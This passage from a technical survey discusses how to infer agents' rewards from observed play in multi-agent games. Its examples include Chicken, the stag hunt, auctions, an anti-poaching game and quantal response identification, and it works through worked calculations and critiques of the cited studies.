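The single-agent inferrer that the method runs for each player must have a property called utility matching. Under every reward in the class, any policy that is optimal for the recovered reward must earn within ε of what the demonstrator earns. The zero reward generally fails this test because it makes every policy optimal, including some that do badly under other rewards.

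For one-shot games, Fu and colleagues prove that the resulting behavior is also nearly an equilibrium under the true rewards. Each of N players optimizes its recovered reward against the demonstrators, and the N new strategies then play one another. If no demonstrator could gain more than δ by deviating, no player using the new strategies can gain more than 2Nε + δ by deviating. The proof replaces the demonstrators with the new strategies one at a time. Each replacement changes a player's reward by at most ε, so all N change it by at most Nε. The bound on the change in the reward from the player's best deviation is slightly smaller. The result requires the reward class to include each player's average reward against any opponents.

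This guarantee requires that players cannot influence one another's transitions between states, which is rarely true in a Markov game. Cloning errors add to the problem. If the cloned policies disagree with the real ones in a fraction c of choices, the utility-matching error can grow by as much as

2 r_max N c / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest possible reward. With two players, r_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, this comes to 4, although a player can earn at most 10 in total. The bound describes the worst case, but it shows how small errors in modeling the partners can add up over a long game.

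### A wrong game with zero regret

Fu and colleagues used Chicken to show what such a method can miss. Driver 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The table here follows the paper's description, in which a driver earns 1 for going straight while the other swerves. The paper's printed table reverses these payoffs if the row player's payoff is listed first. In that case, Driver 2 would prefer to swerve, so the demonstrated pair would not be an equilibrium.

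In the demonstrations, driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always goes straight. The researchers let each driver's reward depend only on that driver's own action and fixed its overall size. IESAR returned these rewards:

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Driver 2 | −0.233 | 0.267 |

Each driver now has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the other does. The conflict is gone, and Fu and colleagues describe the inferred game as cooperative. Yet the demonstrated pair of actions has zero regret in both the original and inferred games.

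Solving this game again does no harm either, because its only equilibrium is the demonstrated one. The true game also has an equilibrium with the drivers' roles reversed and a mixed equilibrium in which each driver goes straight 10 percent of the time.

When driver 1 meets a new partner who always swerves, it should go straight and earn 1, but its recovered reward makes it swerve and earn 0. Driver 2's recovered reward is more dangerous because it makes driver 2 crash every time it meets a new partner who always goes straight, so it gets −10 instead of −1.

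To describe what a reward needs for such encounters, Fu and colleagues define player-agnostic rationality. For every possible behavior of the others, the best reward an agent can achieve must be nearly the same under the recovered reward R̂ᵢ as under the true one:

|max R̂ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − max Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)| < ε, with each maximum over πᵢ.

As written, this condition is too weak. Suppose the true reward is 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, and the recovered reward reverses these values. The best value is 1 under both, but an agent optimizing the recovered reward turns right and gets a true reward of 0. A better test is to have the agent act on the recovered reward against new opponents and measure the true reward it gets. The researchers later did this with auctions.

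### Keep-Away

IESAR was also tested on Keep-Away, a game in which an agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to stop it. The two players' rewards are nearly opposite, and each game lasts 25 steps. This time the recovered rewards were neural networks that took the state and both players' actions as input. The table gives averages over 10 random seeds, with regret and returns measured by the true rewards.

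| | Largest regret | Agent's return | Adversary's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 0.011 | −3.84 | 0.045 |
| Behavior cloning | 0.032 | −3.87 | −0.030 |
| MA-GAIL | 0.033 | −3.94 | 0.155 |
| IESAR | 0.067 | −6.50 | −0.122 |
| Random play | 41.3 | −37.5 | −4.13 |

Fu and colleagues consider the three learning methods roughly equivalent, and their regrets are similar. That is a good result for IESAR, since its theory does not cover games in which players interfere with each other's movements. But the agent's return is more than four standard errors worse with IESAR than in the demonstrations. The players may have settled into another near-equilibrium that is worse for the agent. Or regret may have been higher than the researchers estimated, because their gradient search could miss better replies.

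Behavior cloning did at least as well as IESAR here without inferring any reward, so someone who only wants to replay a game with the same partners may not need to infer one.

### New equilibria in the old game

In Chicken, the recovered game had too few equilibria. It can also have too many. Suppose two stag hunters each earn 3 if both go for the stag, 1 if both go for a hare, and 0 if they choose differently. An observer sees both always go for the stag. In an early version of their study, Freihaut and Ramponi give this example of payoffs that fit:

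| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Under the recovered rewards, it is no longer an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt hare, but the two outcomes in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare are now equilibria. If the hunters optimize the recovered rewards and reach one of those outcomes, the hare hunter earns 0 under the true payoffs and could gain 3 by switching to stag.

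In a game with many steps, such a mistake can be as bad as any mistake could be. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a Markov game in which the players' first joint action sends them to one of three states, where they stay forever. They prove that a reward inferred from one equilibrium can lead to a policy whose Nash gap is of order 1/(1 − γ), even if the observer knows the demonstrated policy and the transitions exactly. If the hunters' payoffs recurred at every later step, the missed gain of 3 would add up to 27 at γ = 0.9 and 297 at γ = 0.99.

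The theorem is stated for any method that returns a nonconstant reward, which seems too broad. When the observed equilibrium is pure, a method could give each agent a reward of 1 for its demonstrated action and 0 for any other. That reward fits the data, and its only equilibrium is the demonstrated one, so solving the game again gives the same behavior. The theorem is better read as a warning about what *can* happen when a reward that fits the data is optimized again.

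Whether the recovered rewards create new equilibria depends on the selection rule. In the table above, a hunter is indifferent between stag and hare when the other goes for the stag. A rule that required a strict preference for the demonstrated action would have excluded both new equilibria. But a reward that makes the demonstrated action dominant is the kind that failed in Chicken when the partner changed, so preventing new equilibria can make a reward less reliable with a new partner.

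In simulations of their Markov game, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards fitted to a single Nash equilibrium introduced new equilibria, which were exploitable under the true rewards. They then compared Nash demonstrations with demonstrations from a quantal response equilibrium in simple games. With the noisy quantal response demonstrations, no new pure equilibria appeared, and the recovered rewards correlated more strongly with the true ones. In each case they inferred rewards using the solution concept that had generated the data, so the advantage came from the information in the demonstrations. Noisy players occasionally try every action, which gives the observer evidence about outcomes that players following an exact Nash equilibrium avoid.

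The stag hunt shows how much this can help. Let hunter 1 have precision λ = 0.5 and hunter 2 have λ = 1, so that they go for the stag 78 and 89 percent of the time. The observer knows both precisions and that the payoffs are symmetric. Write x for the gain from choosing stag over hare when the other goes for the stag, and y for the gain from choosing hare over stag when the other goes for a hare. The logit equations are

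0.89x − 0.11y = ln(0.78/0.22)/0.5 ≈ 2.53 and 0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11) ≈ 2.09.

The two equations give x ≈ 2.97 and y ≈ 1.03, close to the true values of 3 and 1, so the recovered game has the right pure equilibria. This works because the hunters' precisions differ. If the precisions were equal, the hunters would choose stag equally often and the two equations would be the same.

As at the crossing, though, x and y do not tell a planner which joint outcome is best.

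Noisy demonstrations can also require a lot of data. Freihaut and Ramponi derive a bound in which the number of samples that suffices grows as 1/p⁴, where p is the probability of the rarest action, so halving p multiplies that number by 16.

Another safeguard is to keep the equilibrium along with the reward. Goktas and colleagues look for reward parameters together with an equilibrium that reproduces the observed histories on average, and call the pair a simulacrum. Anyone who reuses the pair in the same game does not need to select a new equilibrium. If the partners or rules change, however, the stored strategies may no longer form an equilibrium.

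### Weaker bidders and a changed grid

Fu and colleagues tested the effect of changing partners in a simulated auction with four bidders. Each bidder's value for the item varied from auction to auction, and the bidders' mean values were 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2. They smoothed the rules to make training easier, so the highest bidder was most likely, but not certain, to win. A bidder who outbid a single rival by 1 would win 73 percent of the time.

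IESAR recovered the mean values fairly accurately in first-price, second-price and generalized second-price versions of the auction. In the first-price version, the researchers then lowered the other three bidders' mean values by 1 and measured what bidder 1 earned at the new equilibrium. They compared a one-parameter reward, in which only the bidder's mean value was unknown, with a neural network that had to learn the whole payoff function.

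| Bidder 1's strategy | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True equilibrium | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| One-parameter reward | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Neural reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copying the old strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

When the rivals changed, the one-parameter reward lost almost nothing, while the neural reward's shortfall nearly tripled, from 0.034 to 0.098. Both methods assumed Nash play and used the same demonstrations, so the difference comes from the reward class. The one-parameter reward has the auction's rules built in, and those rules still applied with the new rivals.

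Against the weaker rivals, copying the old strategy earned slightly more than optimizing the neural reward, but its results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.117) that the difference could be due to chance. Copying earned 81 percent of the equilibrium payoff against the original rivals and 83 percent against the weaker ones, so it did not fall further behind the equilibrium. Fu and colleagues argue that copying falls behind because a bidder should bid more aggressively against weaker rivals. That is doubtful, since a bidder with weak competition in an ordinary first-price auction can usually bid less.

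Behavior cloning, which copies observed behavior, did worse when the rules changed. Freihaut and Ramponi trained two agents to reach their goals on a 3 × 3 grid, inferred rewards from their equilibrium, and then altered the grid. In one version, moving up from certain squares succeeded only half the time, and cloning still did reasonably well. In the other, an obstacle blocked the middle of the grid, and the cloned agent 1 never reached its goal, which gave the largest possible Nash gap. Agents that solved the altered game with the inferred rewards did better, especially when the rewards were inferred from more samples. In the original grid, cloning could do better than using inferred rewards when there were few samples.

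This success is consistent with the warning about single equilibria. The researchers chose rewards that made the demonstrated actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible, and reaching a goal square was still worthwhile after the grid changed.

### Choosing what to observe

A leader who plans with a follower's inferred reward faces a similar problem, because the follower will respond to a policy that the observer may never have seen. Bergerault and colleagues study this case under logit play with a known precision. They use two games that look identical to the observer to prove that watching one fixed pair of policies may not be enough.

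Suppose a leader and a follower each choose left or right. In game 1, the follower earns 0.75 for matching the leader and 0.25 otherwise. In game 2, these rewards are reversed. In both games, the leader earns 1 whenever the follower chooses left. When the leader chooses each side with equal probability, the follower has no reason to prefer either side and also splits evenly. Their behavior is then the same in both games, so collecting more observations of it doesn't help identify which game they are playing.

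The difference appears as soon as the leader commits. If the leader always goes left and the follower's precision is 5, the follower goes left 92 percent of the time in game 1 and 8 percent in game 2. A leader that assumes the wrong game therefore earns 0.08 when it could have earned 0.92. Bergerault and colleagues show that a similar pair of games exists for any single policy the leader might use, so the leader cannot avoid the problem by choosing a better one in advance. However, a few observations of the follower's response to a second policy would distinguish these two games.

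Their algorithm chooses such policies by repeating three steps after an optional warm-up. It fits the follower's reward weights by maximum likelihood, finds the leader policy that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, and observes one follower response to that policy. It gives more weight to uncertainty in directions that affect the follower's choices, since errors in other directions do not change what the leader should do.

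The leader's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K observations, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as much data. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, however it chooses its observations. The lower bound on the average loss is

(1/44) · R_max · √(d/K),

where R_max is the leader's largest reward and d is the number of reward features. The main guarantee for the algorithm grows with d instead of √d, so the two results agree about K but leave a gap in d.

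The guarantee also requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with the follower's precision and the size of its reward weights. In the anti-poaching game described next, the formula gives roughly 100,000 warm-up observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiments used 50 or none, and the warm-up made little difference, so in practice the method needed far fewer observations than the theory requires.

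That game models Lobéké National Park in Cameroon and draws on recorded elephant movements. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and a simulated poacher chooses one of 23 areas. Full patrol coverage cuts an area's value to the poacher by two-thirds. The researchers compared six ways of learning the poacher's reward, using up to 1,600 observed actions and 50 random seeds.

Four of the six methods used the same maximum-likelihood estimator and differed only in the patrols they observed: the most informative patrol at each step, a new random patrol at each step, one random patrol throughout, or the optimal patrol throughout. Comparing these four shows the effect of choosing what to observe. When the rangers' only goal was to minimize the poacher's reward, choosing the most informative patrols roughly matched or beat every other method. Observing the optimal patrol came close, but it required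 knowing that patrol in advance.

The advantage was larger when the rangers changed their goals. Bergerault and colleagues reused the inferred poacher reward for ten new ranger objectives that prioritized different parts of the park. An observer who had seen only the best patrol for the old objective knew less about how poachers would respond to the new ones.

A smaller test made informative observations rare by letting only one of the leader's m actions affect the follower's reward. When the leader took that action, the follower made the choice the leader wanted 88 percent of the time, which earned the leader 0.88 on average. Every other action earned a safe 0.75. A leader that had learned nothing about the follower would expect only 0.50 from the informative action and avoid it. The active method found the right answer quickly, and its lead over the two random methods grew with m.

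All these simulated followers obeyed the logit rule that the inferrers assumed. The method also requires a leader that can accept losses while it experiments. Real rangers might hesitate to choose a patrol for the information it would provide when another would protect more elephants that day. So far, the method covers only one-shot games between two players.

### Losses under the right and the wrong assumption

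The failures in Chicken, the stag hunt and the leader-follower game all occurred under the right solution concept. In Chicken, the true payoffs fit the demonstrations under Nash play, correlated equilibrium and centralized control, so switching among these concepts would not have excluded them. They fit under centralized control because every outcome without a crash has a total payoff of 0. The dominant actions came from the reward class and from demonstrations that showed only one outcome.

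Copying behavior without inferring a reward does not remove this kind of loss. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) studies agents that copy a Nash equilibrium directly. Even if they reproduce exactly how often the demonstrators visit each state and take each action there, the theory gives no useful limit on their Nash gap unless the demonstrations cover every state. An opponent may be able to steer these agents into a state the demonstrators never visited.

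A wrong solution concept causes a different problem, as the example of the agents walking home shows. With γ = 0.9, the total reward is 2 × 0.9ⁿ if A waits n turns beside its home for B, and 1 if A goes in alone. A planner therefore makes A wait up to 6 turns.

An observer who sees many such episodes and assumes Nash play infers that, if going in alone is worth 1 to A, arriving with B is worth between 1.88 and 2.09. This reward is wrong but harmless as long as A acts for itself, because A still waits exactly 6 turns.

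Suppose a planner optimizes the inferred rewards, and B's reward for arriving is correctly set to 1. The planner adds that 1 to A's inferred reward of about 2, and so counts B's benefit twice. It makes A wait up to 10 turns, for a true total reward of 0.70, when A could have earned 1 by going in at once.

A matched inferrer that saw A wait only once, for one turn, could make the same mistake, because that wait implies only that a joint arrival is worth at least 1.11 in total. More varied episodes would correct the mistake by narrowing that total to between 1.88 and 2.09. The same episodes make the mismatched inferrer more certain that A alone values a joint arrival at about 2, so the planner keeps waiting too long.

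## Whether the data can reveal a wrong assumption

The observer who wrongly assumed Nash play when A waited for B saw no sign of the error in the data, because the inferred rewards explained every wait. This is silent misspecification, which occurs when some reward in the class the observer considers makes the demonstrations a possible outcome under the wrong solution concept.

Whether the data reveal the mistake depends on the reward class. Suppose the observer assumes that A's reward depends only on A's own arrival, which is worth x. Discounting then makes any wait a loss for A, so no positive x fits A's behavior. The observer can now tell that an assumption is wrong, but not which one. If A actually cares whether B gets home, the error may be in the reward class rather than in the assumption of Nash play.

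Software can also hide a misfit. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) infer rewards by looking for parameters that make every observation a Nash equilibrium. When no parameters do, the exact problem has no solution, so they offer a version that minimizes a loss to find the parameters that violate the equilibrium conditions least. If a method of this kind fixed x at 1, it would return x = 1 for A, with a leftover violation of 0.1 for a one-turn wait at γ = 0.9. This is A's true reward, but the method would return it only because the class contains no other. The violation of 0.1 is the only sign of trouble, and a user who looks only at the inferred reward will miss it.

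### Correlated actions and opposite customs

Correlation between agents' actions in the same state is evidence against both Nash and quantal response play, and a small amount of data can be enough to detect it. If the drivers at the crossing each went 45 percent of the time independently, they would have only about a 1 percent chance of getting through 20 meetings without a crash. A lack of correlation is much weaker evidence that the drivers act independently, because a planner who always sends driver 1 first also produces no correlation.

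Pooling data can also create correlation. Suppose that at one intersection driver 1 always goes and driver 2 always waits, while at another the custom is the reverse. Each custom is a pure Nash equilibrium, and neither intersection shows any correlation because nobody's behavior varies. If an observer pools equal numbers of meetings from both, each driver goes half the time and they never both go. The covariance between their decisions to go is then −0.25, the lowest possible value for two yes-or-no actions, so the pooled data look as if a traffic light were coordinating the drivers.

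The effect of pooling depends on the inference method. Suppose the gain from going alone is g = 1 and a crash is worse than waiting by c − l = 5. Nash inference from only each driver's pooled frequency of going gives c − l = 1 instead of 5. Correlated-equilibrium inference gives only c ≥ l and g ≥ 0, the same conditions that each custom implies separately. The correlated-equilibrium conditions are linear in the frequencies of joint actions, so rewards that satisfy them at every site also satisfy them after pooling. Pooling may therefore weaken the constraints on the rewards, but it can't rule out the true rewards if they are the same at every site.

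Economists have used the same correlation as evidence that data mix several equilibria. De Paula and Tang (2011), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games with Incomplete Information*, study games in which each player has private information about its own payoff. If that information is independent across players, their actions in a given state are correlated only when the data come from more than one equilibrium. The sign of the correlation shows whether players gain by choosing alike or differently. Using data on radio stations, they found that the incentive to air commercials at the same time was stronger during rush hour and in smaller markets. But their model has no shared signal, so if players were responding to one, such as a traffic light, a researcher using the test would wrongly attribute the correlation to multiple equilibria.

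An observer who can follow the same intersection over time can do better. *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types* (De Paula and Tang, 2020) groups games that tend to share an equilibrium, then compares one player's action in one game with another player's action in a different game from the same group. At each intersection, this could mean comparing driver 1's action on Monday with driver 2's on Tuesday. The table gives the pooled covariances when each intersection has its own custom and when a signal instead picks one driver at random for each meeting.

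| | Same meeting | Different meetings, same intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite customs | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| New random signal each time | −0.25 | 0 |

Rare customs are harder to detect. In one two-player example, the covariance across games is −0.084 when two equilibria are equally common, but only −0.030 when one of them has a probability of 0.1.

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) points out that different payoffs can also cause the correlation. For example, driver 1 may be going downhill at one intersection and driver 2 at the other, and stopping is harder for the driver going downhill. Comparing Monday with Tuesday doesn't help, because the hill is there on both days. The 2020 test for one-shot games avoids the problem by assuming that private information is independent across the games in a group.

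The observer can at least check whether the sites should be pooled. Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016), in *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*, propose tests of whether different markets have the same choice probabilities, transition probabilities and long-run distribution of states. Because the intersections have opposite customs, a few meetings at each would be enough to reject pooling them. The observer could then infer rewards separately for each site and avoid the false estimate of c − l = 1, even without knowing why the sites differ.

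### A perfect fit in a single game

Quantal response equilibrium has often fitted human behavior much better than Nash equilibrium. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, ask how much such a fit proves. In the general form, each player adds a random error with mean zero to the expected payoff of each action, then picks the action with the highest total. The logit formula is the special case in which the errors are independent draws from a particular distribution.

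They prove that without such a restriction, quantal response can match any choice frequencies in any single game, as long as each player takes every action with positive probability. This holds even when the errors are independent across actions, or when they are correlated but have the same distribution for every action.

For example, suppose that action 1 pays 1 less than action 2, yet a player chooses it 90 percent of the time. This can happen if action 1 has an error of +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero, and action 2 has an error of +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. Action 1 then has the higher payoff plus error whenever its error is positive, which is 90 percent of the time. The definition requires continuous errors, but smoothed versions of these distributions work too.

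This problem is even more serious for reward inference than for testing. If known payoffs put no limit on the frequencies, an inferrer that allowed such errors could not use the frequencies to rule out any reward. Whatever a logit inferrer learns from a single game therefore depends on the logit restriction. However, the theorem matches each player's frequencies separately, so an observer can still test whether the players act independently.

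Several restrictions make the concept testable again:

- *Treat all actions alike.* If swapping the errors between actions doesn't change their joint distribution, better actions must be more common. This rules out the player above. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, impose the requirement directly on how players respond to payoffs.
- *Keep the error distribution the same when payoffs change.* If action 1 now pays as much as action 2, its share can't fall below 90 percent.
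- *Keep the errors the same when actions are removed.* Suppose a player picks action 3 10 percent of the time from three actions, and 60 percent of the time when only one of the other two is available. Each increase looks reasonable, but together they are too large. The two 60s may add up to at most 100 + 10 = 110 percent. The test requires expected payoffs to stay the same when an action disappears, for example because the opponents' payoffs don't depend on what this player does.

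The second restriction is the basis of *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019). For two games with expected payoffs u and u′ and choice probabilities p and p′, its simplest condition is

Σⱼ (p′ⱼ − pⱼ)(u′ⱼ − uⱼ) ≥ 0, summed over the player's actions j.

Suppose action 1's payoff rises by 1, action 2's stays the same, and action 1's share drops from 90 to 80 percent. Multiplying each action's payoff change by its change in share and adding the results gives −0.1, so the test rejects quantal response. In laboratory games, the test rejected quantal response when all subjects were pooled, but when they were tested individually, it failed to reject it for more than half of them. Pooling people who respond differently may explain part of this difference, but the test also has less power with one person's data.

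### Games with changed payoffs

Two models that fit the same behavior equally well can make different predictions once payoffs change. Suppose both drivers go 45 percent of the time, independently, and g = 1. As before, the Nash inferrer finds c − l = 1.22 and the logit inferrer with λ = 1 finds 1.67. Now someone pays each driver an extra 1 for getting through alone, so g = 2. The Nash model predicts that each driver will go 2/(2 + 1.22), or 62 percent, of the time, while the logit model predicts 52 percent.

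If λ is unknown, one such change may not be enough. With a suitable λ, the logit model can match any share from just above 45 percent to almost 62 percent. An observed share of 55 percent would count against Nash play, but under the logit model it would only determine λ, so the observer would need another change to test that model. A share of 70 percent would count against both models.

*Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) gives an example in which two solution concepts fit the data equally well but disagree about whether a policy helps or harms. Two firms decide whether to enter a market. Firm i earns η − eᵢ if it enters alone and −eᵢ if both enter, where η is the profit a firm loses when the other also enters and eᵢ is a cost that the firms know but the researcher doesn't. A firm with a negative cost profits from entering whatever the other does. When both costs are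 between 0 and η, each firm wants to enter only if the other stays out.

In a pure Nash equilibrium, exactly one firm enters in that case. But if firms fear the worst when they can't predict their rival, both stay out. The researcher sees only how often each outcome occurs and has to infer η from these frequencies. Suppose the costs are independent standard normal variables, the firms are in fact cautious, and η = 1.28. The table shows what happens if the government pays firm 1 a subsidy of 0.36 for entering alone.

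| | Cautious firms (true) | Nash play (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| η | 1.28 | 0.22 |
| Both enter | 25% | 25% |
| Only firm 1, only firm 2 | 29%, 29% | 29%, 29% |
| Neither enters | 17% | 17% |
| Neither enters, with the subsidy | 18.5% | 11.6% |

The Nash model assumes that the firm with the lower cost enters when either could. It fits the data perfectly with η at about one-sixth of its true value, but it wrongly predicts that the subsidy will reduce the number of unserved markets. The subsidy increases that number because it makes firm 1 willing to enter alone in more markets, and in many of these both firms then stay out.

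A trial of the subsidy would expose the mistake, as would data on markets that firm 2 almost certainly stays out of, for instance because they are very far from its other operations. In those markets, firm 1 enters whenever its cost is below η, which is 90 percent of the time, while the Nash model predicts that it enters 59 percent of the time.

Kashaev and Salcedo generalize this idea. They assume that the researcher observes something about each firm, such as its distance from the market, that varies widely and affects behavior only through that firm's payoff. They also assume that costs are normally distributed and that firms never choose actions ruled out by repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated ones. Under these conditions, the researcher can determine whether Nash play generated the data. An extension covers firms that maximize their joint profit, as under centralized control, although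 some payoff parameters then remain unknown.

The requirement that the observed variable affect behavior only through payoffs is essential. Without it, Nash play can be impossible to distinguish from other behavior, even if the payoff parameters are known. The researcher sees only averages over the hidden costs, and departures from Nash play at some costs can offset departures at others, leaving those averages unchanged.

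An observer who can intervene can change the payoffs instead of waiting for them to vary. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) presents an algorithm that lets a principal learn agents' utilities in a repeated game by adding payments and sending signals, without assuming that the agents play an equilibrium.

### Estimating how people choose when payoffs are known

If the payoffs are known, researchers can estimate the rules by which people choose instead of assuming them. *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games* (Kline, 2018) does this with data from an earlier experiment, in which 88 people each played 16 guessing games without learning their opponents' choices. Players earned more the closer their guess was to a target multiple of the other player's guess.

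In one game, a player chose a number from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7, while the opponent chose from 100 to 900 with a target of 0.5. The Nash choice is 100. A player who expects the opponent to choose at random responds to the average of 500 and picks 0.7 × 500 = 350. A player who expects the opponent to reason this way picks 105. Kline also included looser reasoning, in which people pick at random from all the numbers or from those that are a best response to something the opponent might do.

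Data from one game can't show whether people differ from one another or each person varies their reasoning. Half the choices may follow rule A because half the people always use it, or because everyone uses it half the time. If everyone plays a second game, 50 percent of people use rule A both times in the first case, but only 25 percent do in the second case. Kline proves that 2R − 1 suitable games are enough to identify R types of people, where each type may mix several rules.

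His preferred model has five types, which requires nine games. The largest type, 44 percent of people, chose at random from the whole range about half the time. The type that used the Nash rule most often, 15 percent of people, used it for 45 percent of its choices. Across all types, weighted by size, only about 11 percent of choices came from the Nash rule. The number of types is less certain, since a model with six scored almost as well.

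Even when the payoffs are known, the observer has to make some assumptions. Kline shows that the observer must limit the candidate rules in advance, because infinitely many rules match any set of choices but differ in games nobody has played. The analysis also requires an assumption about how people pick from a range of acceptable numbers. The range always includes the Nash number, so without that assumption, looser reasoning could produce exactly the same choices as Nash play.

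An observer could use this approach for calibration by having the agents play games with known payoffs and estimating how they choose, before inferring their rewards in the game of interest. This works only if the agents reason the same way in both settings. Kline considers only rules that an individual can follow alone, so to detect a planner or a shared signal, the observer would need to record the agents' joint behavior in the games with known payoffs.

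### Selecting or averaging over solution concepts

In 2026, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues still called the choice of solution concept a central challenge of inverse learning. Some recent methods assume a solution concept and automatically choose only the parameters within it. Virk and colleagues estimate the precision of play along with the rewards, and return a set of possible values when the data can't determine both. With N observations, their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but only if the agents play a quantal response equilibrium. Cui and colleagues assume Nash play and, among the parameters that fit, choose those farthest, in angle, from violating any condition. Their method outperformed earlier ones in price competition, traffic routing and a third class of games. These results support the selection rule and algorithm, but they don't show whether Nash play was the right assumption.

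An inferrer could fit several solution concepts and weight each by how well it predicts new data. This helps only if the concepts make different predictions. In the entry game, cautious play and Nash play predict the same probability distribution over outcomes, so the weights would stay at their starting values unless something changed, such as the introduction of the subsidy.

Averaging the rewards themselves would also be a mistake. At the crossing, the midpoint of the Nash and logit estimates is c − l = 1.44. With g = 1, drivers would then go 41 percent of the time under Nash play and 47 percent under logit play with λ = 1, and neither matches the observed 45 percent. It is safer to average predictions, pairing each reward with the solution concept used to infer it.

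### A full cross-comparison

To measure the effect of the solution concept, researchers would generate demonstrations under each concept and run every inferrer on every data set. The grid-game study didn't do this, but the two-driver game is small enough to work out the full comparison by hand.

Let g = 1, l = 0.5 and c = 2.5, so the true value of c − l is 2. The observer knows the exact frequencies and knows that the drivers have the same payoffs and that g = 1. Nobody applies a selection rule. The Nash and logit inferrers use each driver's frequency, and the other two use joint actions. The table gives the inferred value of c − l.

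| Demonstrations | Nash | Correlated | Logit, λ = 1 | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash: each goes 33% | 2 | 2 | 4.08 | −1 |
| Correlated: three crash-free outcomes, equally often | 2 | at least 1 | 4.08 | at least −1 |
| Logit, λ = 1: each goes 43% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 | −1 |
| Planner: sends one driver at random | 1 | at least 0 | 1 | at least −1 |

The data can't reveal a mismatch between Nash and logit play, because each inferrer exactly reproduces the frequencies that the other kind of play generates. When a signal or a planner coordinates the drivers, the Nash and logit inferrers don't account for the correlation between the drivers' actions, but a test of the joint actions would detect it. The centralized inferrer can explain mixed Nash play only by assigning every outcome the same total reward, which makes a crash no worse in total than any other outcome. The frequencies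 are consistent with this, so ruling it out requires outside knowledge that crashes are harmful.

A mismatch isn't always harmful. The correlated inferrer gets the right answer from mixed Nash data because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. The Nash inferrer also gets the right answer from the correlated data, but only by coincidence.

In larger games, the inferrers should share a reward class, prior, regularizer and sample size. Otherwise, differences in their results may reflect the estimator rather than the assumed solution concept, as with LBR-ML's advantage over ICE. Even a shared prior can favor one inferrer. On the correlated data, picking the value nearest to a prior guess of 2 makes the correlated inferrer exactly right, while a guess of 0 makes it return 1. The experiment should therefore repeat every comparison with several priors, including poor ones. It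 should also use many independent samples and check that the search never returns a reward that scores worse than the true one on the inferrer's own objective.

The equilibrium should be chosen with the same care. If the Nash demonstrations came from the pure equilibrium in which driver 1 always goes, the Nash inferrer would learn only that c − l is at least 0, instead of exactly 2. Each data set should therefore come from a single, recorded equilibrium. The experiment should cover several equilibria of each game and report their results separately. For correlated play, these could include the corners of the set of correlated equilibria and the maximum-entropy equilibrium. A separate experiment should test the effect of pooling data from different equilibria.

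Researchers should report several measures of error because the measures can disagree. For example, the logit inferrer estimates 4.08 from the mixed Nash data. If the drivers play the mixed Nash equilibrium of the game with that estimate, each goes 20 percent of the time instead of 33. Under the true rewards, either driver could then gain 0.33 per meeting by always going, so the Nash gap rises from 0 to 0.33. But both drivers are better off because they crash less often, and their average reward rises from −0.17 to −0.02.
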